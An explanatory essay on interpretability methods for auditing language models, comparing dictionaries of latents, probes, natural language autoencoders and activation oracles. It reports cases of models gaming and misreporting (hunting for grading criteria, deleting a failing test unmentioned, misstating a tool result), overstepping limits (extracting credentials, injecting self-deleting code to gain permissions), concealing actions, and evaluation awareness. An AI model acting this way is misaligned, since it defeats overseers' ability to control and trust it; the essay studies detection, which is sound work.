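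Ranking latents by how much their activity rose missed part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. Turning several of them back up made the misaligned models behave well again. Turning down many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to misalign it. An audit that checks only for new dangerous activity could therefore miss a loss of protective activity.

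*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject. The researchers then chose among these by hand, favouring latents whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxic content or manipulation, or, among those that fell, refusal and empathy. This is a sensible way to find more latents of a known type, but it makes the researchers less likely to notice an explanation they weren't expecting.

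Wang and colleagues report that the dictionary led them to the toxic persona faster than simpler methods for finding directions. They also had a clue from o3-mini, a reasoning model they had trained to give bad answers, which sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning in this way. Subtracting the original model's average activations from the retrained model's would probably have given a direction that worked for steering, but without a million other latents to compare it with or a set of texts to explain it. The repair didn't need a dictionary, since training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment in a model that had learned from insecure code.

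### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

Anthropic made a similar comparison in September 2025, as part of what it believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the interpretability team compared the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team used one dictionary for both versions, after checking that its reconstruction error and sparsity were about the same for each.

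Among the latents whose activity had grown most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, four were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". In one set of tests, the team measured activity on the prompts alone, so the latents could not have been responding to anything the model wrote about being tested.

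The pattern was less obvious than it seems from those four labels. The same top-ten lists included latents for colons in JSON data, word fragments and sexual role-play. Somebody had to decide which entries were interesting, and people had rewritten all four labels by hand.

The team then tried suppressing the model's evaluation awareness. They used 14 directions: the four latents, six other latents related to fiction, simulation or being tested, and four *contrast vectors*. They made each contrast vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from its activations on another, such as "The following is a fictional scenario". The results varied a lot between tests.

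| Test | Said it might be a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The increase on the invented temptations is fairly convincing, because suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. The change on research sabotage is weak evidence, because it was only one or a few responses out of 50. In all three tests, Sonnet 4.5 still did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 normally did. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not most of it, seems to have depended on treating the scenarios as tests. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather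 than pursuing its own goals.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the directions combined the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, so that suppressing them weakened both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts never mentioned good or bad behaviour.

Neel Nanda used this study in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods. He is right that the contrast vectors worked. In one scenario the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when the team suppressed the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation". In longer audits, several kinds of bad behaviour increased when the team suppressed either a latent for fake or suspicious content or a contrast vector for fictional as opposed to real scenarios. So the team could have done the suppression without a dictionary.

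But Nanda leaves out how the team came to focus on evaluation awareness. The rise of those four latents was one reason. The other was that remarks about being tested appeared increasingly often in the model's answers, where anyone could have read them. Nanda also describes Sonnet 4.5 as vastly better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic is more cautious, citing the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic thinks that what grew during training was the prominence of the recognition.

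Another cheap method pointed the same way. *Logit diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}).$$

If the new model gives a token a score of 3 and the old one gives it 2, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 4. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the resulting model said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answer. This method needs two models but no dictionary. The dictionary added evidence that the model already recognized tests while reading the prompt, before it began to answer.

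By February 2026 Anthropic had stopped using latents for this kind of suppression, and it used only contrast vectors for Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluation awareness has remained a concern. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

### Watching for chosen concepts during training

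Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe a more routine use of dictionaries, which is to check whether particular concepts are active during a model's training. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed concepts in advance, such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness. An automated system wrote pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts and used them to find the matching latents. Anthropic then monitored those latents on a sample of post-training transcripts.

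In April 2026 Anthropic described a larger version of this system for Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged a transcript if any latent's highest activity was in the top 1% of values measured on a comparison set. With 50 latents that fire independently, this rule would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Many flags would also be irrelevant, since a latent for deception fires when the model reads or writes a story about deception. Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

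Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring Mythos Preview's latents, but it never used the latents' activity as a reward or penalty. In one training episode, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score, which it eventually found. In another, latents for "security bypass" and "snooping" fired when the model, unable to finish a web browser task with the tools it had, opened the application finder and ran system commands from there. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The result was acceptable, but a latent for guilt over wrongdoing fired while the model considered the idea. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach a model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as wrong.

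All three actions were visible in the transcripts, so a language model reading the transcripts could have flagged the same episodes. The guilt latent is the best argument for examining the model's internals, because emptying a file looks harmless in a transcript. Even in this case, the latent's activity doesn't prove that guilt, or anything like it, affected what the model did.

Monitoring gave a rough estimate of how often evaluation awareness occurred in Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning. Excluding false positives, the relevant latents fired on about one in 1,000 transcripts. They led Anthropic to training tasks that made the model suspicious, such as tasks with an empty database or a false theorem. But the model usually also wrote down its suspicion, so a text search would have found most of these tasks. Anthropic already had pairs of texts for each concept and could have used them to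 train probes directly. A dictionary is more useful here if one set of latents can serve many purposes, including detecting concepts that the team adds later.

### What made the model do it?

A latent's label can suggest the wrong explanation for a behaviour. Anthropic found a case of this in Opus 4.6. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Latents for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected deliberate deception.

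They then made an attribution graph, which showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended more to its own earlier calculation than to the tool's result. That is a more innocent explanation for the wrong report. But deception latents fired after the model had written 491, which suggests that it then represented the statement as misleading. A simple test also suggested this: when the researchers had the model continue the conversation by writing the user's next message, it produced questions like "hmm, are you sure?" A list of active latents would have shown that deception was involved somewhere, but the researchers needed to know the order of events and the connections between latents to understand what had happened. Anthropic describes no experiment that changed the activity of these latents, so this explanation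 has less support than the one for the toxic persona.

In another case, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the signing credentials were missing. The model searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for unsafe or risky code fired throughout and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the memory. An intervention contradicted the natural expectation that turning this latent up would make the behaviour worse and turning it down would stop it.

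Anthropic found that the behaviour became rarer in *both* directions:

- When the team turned the latent down, the model stuck to ordinary ways of doing the task and didn't consider searching the memory.
- When they turned it up, the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

In some other scenarios, turning up a latent of this kind slightly increased the misbehaviour, but turning it up a lot decreased it. Anthropic thinks these latents represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect when activity is high. If that's right, a monitor can use such a latent to find transcripts worth reading, but a developer can't assume that misbehaviour will rise and fall with the latent's activity.

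Dictionaries were less helpful in explaining destructive actions, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work without permission. The team cut real sessions off just before the destructive step, then had the model continue while steering it with latents or with directions for emotions and personality traits. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while adding frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Interventions confirmed this surprising finding, but the emotion and personality directions came mainly from contrasting texts, not from the dictionary.

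Anthropic's team also tried to find out why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during post-training. Model diffing had worked well on this question for GPT-4o, but it mostly failed here. The effect of steering with a given latent often changed as training went on, and it was not clearly related to how much the latent's activity had shifted. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, and sometimes turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. OpenAI's study compared models before and after a short course of training on bad advice, while Anthropic was trying to explain the results of long and varied training. Wang and colleagues had warned that the OpenAI method might not carry over to that setting.

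Missing entries also limited what the dictionary could show. Mythos Preview was supposed to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion. On roughly 10% of the tokens, a tool that translates activations into text indicated that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. A latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but Anthropic found no latent for graders. Anthropic trusted the translations and suspected that its dictionary was too small to have learned the feature.

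Latents have been most informative when a model's stated reason is plausible but may not be the whole truth. In one rare episode, an early version of Mythos Preview injected code into a configuration file to get permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and made the code delete itself after running. It wrote in a code comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote and ran the code, and translations of its activations included references to avoiding detection. In another episode, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then used it and tried to hide this by making its stated uncertainty look believable. No worrying latents had fired when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which supports the view that the search was an honest mistake. Catching the cover-up didn't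 require a dictionary, because the model had written out its plan to avoid suspicion. Anthropic did not report changing the latents' activity in either case to see whether the concealment would stop.

In September 2026, Anthropic again encountered the limits of a model's stated reasons when it revised its explanation of several cyber incidents involving its models. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, its July explanation had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. The September version used probes, an analysis of activations and repeated runs from the same transcripts. This supports checking a model's account of itself against other evidence, but it isn't evidence for dictionaries in particular, because Anthropic used several methods at once.

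### From single tokens to whole conversations

Investigations like these usually start with a transcript that someone has already flagged. Finding unexpected patterns across many long transcripts is harder, because an ordinary dictionary gives a separate set of active latents for every token. Even a short transcript can have thousands of active latents, and Anthropic notes that many are "boring" ones about syntax or wording.

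Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduced this by training on whole turns of a conversation. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Averaging keeps what is common to many tokens and dilutes what occurs on only a few. Suppose a turn has 200 tokens. A feature for its topic is present at strength 1 on all of them, and a feature for one unusual word is present at strength 10 on a single token. In the average, the topic still has strength 1, but the word has a strength of only 0.05.

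The team tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with 32,768 latents, about 128 of them active per turn. They trained on 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million tokens in the same data, and training took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

In one test conversation, the model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary dictionary's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which is much more useful to someone looking for errors.

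Der and colleagues compared the two approaches more systematically, using Claude as the judge. One way to summarise a turn with the ordinary dictionary is to rank each latent by its highest activity on any token.

| Test | Turn-averaged latents | Ordinary latents, ranked by highest activity |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right turn out of ten from its latents' descriptions | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Preferred as the more complete description of a turn | 79.7% | 20.3% |

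Ordinary latents often respond to a text's exact words, so they are better for identifying a particular text, while turn-averaged latents are better for describing its general character. This held for documents about 150 times longer than the average training example, though the team looked at only a handful of examples.

The result in the second row has a limitation for safety work. The judge compared each set of latents with a summary that Claude had written by reading the turn, and such a summary is an easier way to learn anything it contains. Turn-averaged latents would be more useful if they revealed something about a turn that a reader would miss, but this test couldn't measure that. Averaging can also dilute a brief signal. If a model considers concealing something on four tokens out of 2,000, averaging reduces that signal by a factor of 500.

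Averaging makes it much easier to trace causes through a long conversation. Der and colleagues studied a 14-turn chat in which the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Automatic pruning cut their attribution graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and from these they picked out a chain by hand. Latents for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns led to one for jailbreak attempts, which led to one for repetitive text. With ordinary latents, the same search led back to chemical names and JSON, which don't explain the breakdown.

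They tested connections like these with 36,000 interventions on 300 other conversations, across three dictionary designs. Changing one latent almost always moved the next in the predicted direction. The sizes of the effects matched the predictions less well for turn-averaged latents than for ordinary ones, and the match got worse in longer conversations. They measured only how latents affect one another, not what the model wrote, so the explanation of the 14-turn breakdown is still a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to suppress the jailbreak latent in that conversation and see whether the model still repeats itself.

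## When does a tool without a catalogue do better?

Auditors could often have got the same answer from methods that take less effort, so a dictionary is worth using only if it does something those methods can't, or does it better. When researchers could name the property they wanted and had examples of it, simpler tools have mostly worked better than dictionaries. The case for dictionaries is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, although there has been a serious alternative for that task too since May 2026.

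### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well a dictionary could help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

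They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. They expected the dictionary to have an advantage on the test set, because a probe that uses the whole activation can fit accidental patterns in its training data, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better than the latents on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers were compared by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random harmful prompt than to a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary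 further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the useful information was in the reconstruction error. When the team trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A fall of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

The probes did benefit from the dictionary, which helped the researchers prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes. Even so, these results contributed to the team's decision to give dictionary research a lower priority.

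### The same contest on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might have been an unrepresentative test case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence logically implies another. Their dictionary classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The other classifiers applied five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, directly to the activations.

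If a researcher tries many classifiers and reports whichever does best on the test data, some will look good by luck. The team avoided this by choosing a method for each task on separate validation data. They then compared test results with and without dictionary classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a dictionary classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made test results slightly worse on average.

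Dictionaries also did not consistently help in harder conditions, such as when there were as few as two training examples, the classes were very uneven or labels were randomly flipped. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, dictionary classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

One comparison shows how a weak baseline can mislead. When dictionary classifiers and ordinary probes both used only a prompt's last token, the dictionary classifiers won 2.2% of the time. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a pattern in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared after a search for a strong alternative.

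### AxBench: detection and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took their concepts from the published descriptions of latents in Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2, with 500 concepts at each of four places in two models, so every concept already had a catalogue entry. Language models wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included passages that used a related word in a different sense.

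For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
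| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | n/a |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (a small set of added weights) | n/a | 0.615 |

The difference between 0.695 and 0.917 shows that reading descriptions is an unreliable way to search a catalogue. The dictionary usually contained a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but often it wasn't the one whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about individual words, partly explain the poor result. But choosing a latent with labelled examples gives up the dictionary's main advantage, and it did hardly better than counting words.

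The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was worse than the latents at steering. Prompting was by far the best at steering, which is unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions.

Later work found that the dictionaries do contain some latents that steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They screened the latents for how strongly they affect the model's output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about the same as AxBench's LoRA figure, though still worse than prompting. This doesn't show that someone with a particular concept in mind will find a latent for it, because Jørgensen and Hansen let the matches determine the concepts.

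### Why a probe can win

A probe is fitted to the exact distinction the researcher wants, while the dictionary was trained without regard to it. The dictionary also computes its latents from the activation, so they contain no information about the text that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. They could still help a classifier learn from fewer examples by giving it sensible concepts to choose from, but the tests with scarce data found no consistent gain.

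A catalogue can also divide the concept into pieces. Suppose a latent fires on a share $r$ of harmful requests and never on harmless ones. On the other harmful requests it is silent, so they tie with every harmless request, and a tie counts as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r).$$

A latent for scam emails that detects a third of the harmful requests scores only 0.67, even with no false alarms. A probe can combine the directions for scams, malware and weapons, including any directions the dictionary has no latents for.

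Some latents respond to a narrower range of text than their descriptions suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues found one for "mentions of living rooms" that scored 0.99 on English text and 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A safety monitor based on a latent like this could fail when the user switched languages.

A dictionary may also have found a concept that the model uses but that differs slightly from the human one. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post called such a concept "schmarmful intent". Its latent would detect harmful requests poorly but predict well how the model will treat them. The comparisons with probes measured only agreement with human labels.

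Those labels can be wrong, and a probe learns their mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to check labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority of the models disagreed with 25% of the labels checked. On the disputed sentences, one latent that responds to ungrammatical text did considerably better than logistic regression. The researchers had trained the regression on the faulty labels, whereas they had used the labels only to choose the latent. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

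### Known concepts and unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these failures all come from using dictionaries for the wrong job. In detection and steering, the researcher already has a concept in mind. They argue that dictionaries do better when the researcher is trying to find the concept, as in "Which concepts predict that people will click on a headline?" or "What does a model represent after writing the first line of a poem?" The concept may be a familiar one, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

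This rule fits much of the evidence. OpenAI's dictionary ranked a toxic persona among a million other latents without the researchers having to think of it first, as a probe would have required. The question-mark latent is a smaller example. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that dictionaries have had some success with known concepts, especially when cost matters.

But the rule is based on comparing dictionaries with tools that aren't built for discovery, and sometimes even those tools can discover what a dictionary would. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to discover that AI-written passages ended in a full stop more often than human ones in a dataset for telling the two apart. They then ran an ordinary probe trained on the same dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw.

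Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's auditing game, raised a different problem when discussing Google DeepMind's results. Researchers may know exactly which concept they care about but be unable to collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might report what it believes to be true, or what it thinks the human believes. Both give the same answer whenever the human is right, so researchers can't tell them apart using ordinary data. Marks thinks working on problems like this is more valuable than discovering unexpected dangers, which he estimates makes up about 35% of interpretability's expected value.

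His own example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Researchers can read the descriptions of its latents and switch off the ones for gender, without any labelled examples of gender. This is an advantage in principle, though deleting gendered words also worked well. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

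Marks also disputes what the harmful-intent test showed. He thinks even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier generalise, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In his view, a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the classifier may use. Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure that an ideal dictionary should beat a probe. Their result is therefore strong evidence for using probes to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about whether dictionaries find a model's real features.

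### Translating an activation into sentences

A dictionary can describe an activation only with entries it already has. Natural language autoencoders remove this restriction by using sentences instead of latents. Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), explaining that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs was still hard to read.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. It uses two further copies of the model under study, a *verbalizer* and a *reconstructor*, and trains them as follows:

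1. Take an activation $h$ from one layer of the original model and rescale it to a standard length.
2. Insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$, which is four or five short passages about what the activation represents.
3. Give only the text to the reconstructor, which has to produce the original list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$, where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt.
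5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors.

Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable. If the two copies start from scratch, they can develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, and later penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After the training on summaries, the explanations captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. By this measure, the explanations leave out about as much as large dictionaries do, or more, although the two were measured on different models and layers.

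To check for a hidden code in the explanations, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

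### What the translations found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case with a Russian reply, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers then found faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

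A probe for Russian would have detected the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one. A dictionary might also have shown it. The explanations gave the team a readable hypothesis that they could check against the training data.

The team also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response into explanations, and counted the response as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested.

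The rates depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$). The measure also missed awareness on a blackmail test, where suspicion appeared more often in the model's own statements than in the explanations. However, the measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably recommend it for comparing situations, but not for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested.

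### A rematch of the auditing game

The best direct comparison of natural language autoencoders with dictionaries uses the auditing-game model that secretly exploited biases in reward models. In the original game, every team with a dictionary also had the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by giving an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools. They trained both the dictionary and the autoencoder on general text, without the documents that had taught the model about the biases.

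To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, and not just that it behaved oddly. The main results were these:

- Auditors with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an explanation that referred to "known reward model biases".
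- Dictionaries didn't reliably help with any combination of tools. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.
- When auditors could search just the part of the training data that contained the revealing documents, a text search worked well and the explanations added nothing.

This is a problem for the rule about known and unknown concepts. The auditor used a dictionary to look for something unknown, as the rule recommends, but the dictionary failed because it had no entry for the answer. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with a dictionary whose training data included the relevant documents. A dictionary is therefore suited to discovering unknown concepts only if they were common enough in its training data.

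The comparison covers a single model with an artificial goal. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had also learned indirectly from the revealing documents, and some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory rather than from the activation. An auditor can still follow up a clue that came from memory, but it is weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from a later one named particular biases but not the general idea. The explanations didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

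### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer researchers' questions about a model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in December 2025. The training questions have answers known from the text that produced the activations. An oracle might suit Marks's problem, where researchers know which concept they are looking for but have no examples of it, because they need only ask a question. But the oracle has to generalise from its training questions to questions about the model's hidden reasoning, for which nobody can supply the right answers for training.

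An oracle may also guess when asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a response on electronic locks, it confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An unprompted explanation that mentions Russian is therefore better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?" These oracles had minimal training, however, and a better one might be less suggestible.

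The *Jacobian lens*, which Neuronpedia added to its public tools in July 2026, outputs words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make the model favour. Its fixed list is the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to train a dictionary or label its entries.

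Averaging gives misleading results when a few positions have extreme values. If an entry in the table is 1 at nine positions and −40 at a tenth, the average is −3.1, which has the wrong sign for the first nine. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

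### The price of free text

Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce made-up claims. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer's output included a historical source that was not in the passage. Such errors stayed about equally common throughout training. Broad claims about a text's subject were more often right than specific details, as were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens compared with isolated ones. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but to check a claim about what the model intends, they need other evidence, such as an intervention or the training data.

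A verbalizer also has no inventory to examine, so nobody can list every concept that might appear in its output or count those that never would. It may describe the same activation differently each time, whereas a latent always gives the same number for the same activation. A team can therefore measure a latent's false alarms, set a threshold and look for the latent in other versions of the model.

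The model that writes the explanations could add inferences that the activation doesn't support, or fail to express something that a probe can detect, such as the trigger for a backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may be honest even about a dishonest model, because it is rewarded for describing the activation fully. But the reward depends on how much of the activation the text helps to rebuild, so omitting a dangerous intention that contributes little to the activation's variance would reduce the reward only slightly, a weakness that sparse autoencoders share.

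Finally, the method is slow to use. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took 16 GPUs a day and a half, which is modest compared with training a large set of dictionaries. But each activation needs an explanation of about 500 tokens, so translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Probes and dictionaries need only some arithmetic per token, so they are much more practical for monitoring everything a model does.

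| Question | Tool to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is this property present? (with labelled examples) | Probe | It learns errors and accidental patterns in the examples |
| Is this property present? (without labelled examples) | Activation oracle, or latents or neurons chosen by hand | The oracle guesses, or the chosen units cover only part of the property |
| How can we make the model do this? | Prompting, then fine-tuning | The change may not hold in unusual situations |
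| What is the model representing here? | Natural language autoencoder, or the Jacobian lens for a quick look | The text contains inventions, or single words are too crude |
| Which concepts distinguish these two models or sets of texts? | Dictionary | It has no entry for the concept that matters |
| Which internal steps produced this answer? | Attribution graph built from latents or neurons | Part of the computation is missing from the graph |
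| Are any of these chosen concepts active in millions of transcripts? | Probes, or latents tested on examples | They miss cases unlike those in the tests |

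## What does it mean when a catalogue shows nothing dangerous?

Most of the successes described so far were discoveries. Researchers found a toxic persona in GPT-4o and signs of concealment in Mythos Preview, and it didn't matter how many other features their dictionaries lacked. But when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, auditors have often searched and found nothing alarming.

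Researchers can show that something is present by studying which text makes a single latent fire, how often it fires on the wrong text, and whether changing it changes what the model does. To show that something is absent, they have to know how likely they would have been to find it if it were there, which depends on everything the catalogue leaves out.

### How much safer is a model after a clean search?

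Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous feature, and auditors using the catalogue have a 60% chance of noticing the feature if it is there. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the feature, and the auditors would notice it in 60 and miss it in 40. If they never raise false alarms, they would also find nothing in the 900 models without it. Of the 940 models with clean results, 40, or about 4.3%, would have the feature.

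With a 10% chance of noticing, the auditors would miss the feature in 90 models. Then 90 of the 990 clean results would be wrong, or about 9.1%, so the search would have changed very little. In general, if $p$ is the probability of danger before the search and $d$ is the chance of noticing it, the probability after a clean search is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

| Chance of noticing the feature | Probability of danger after a clean search (10% before) |
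|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

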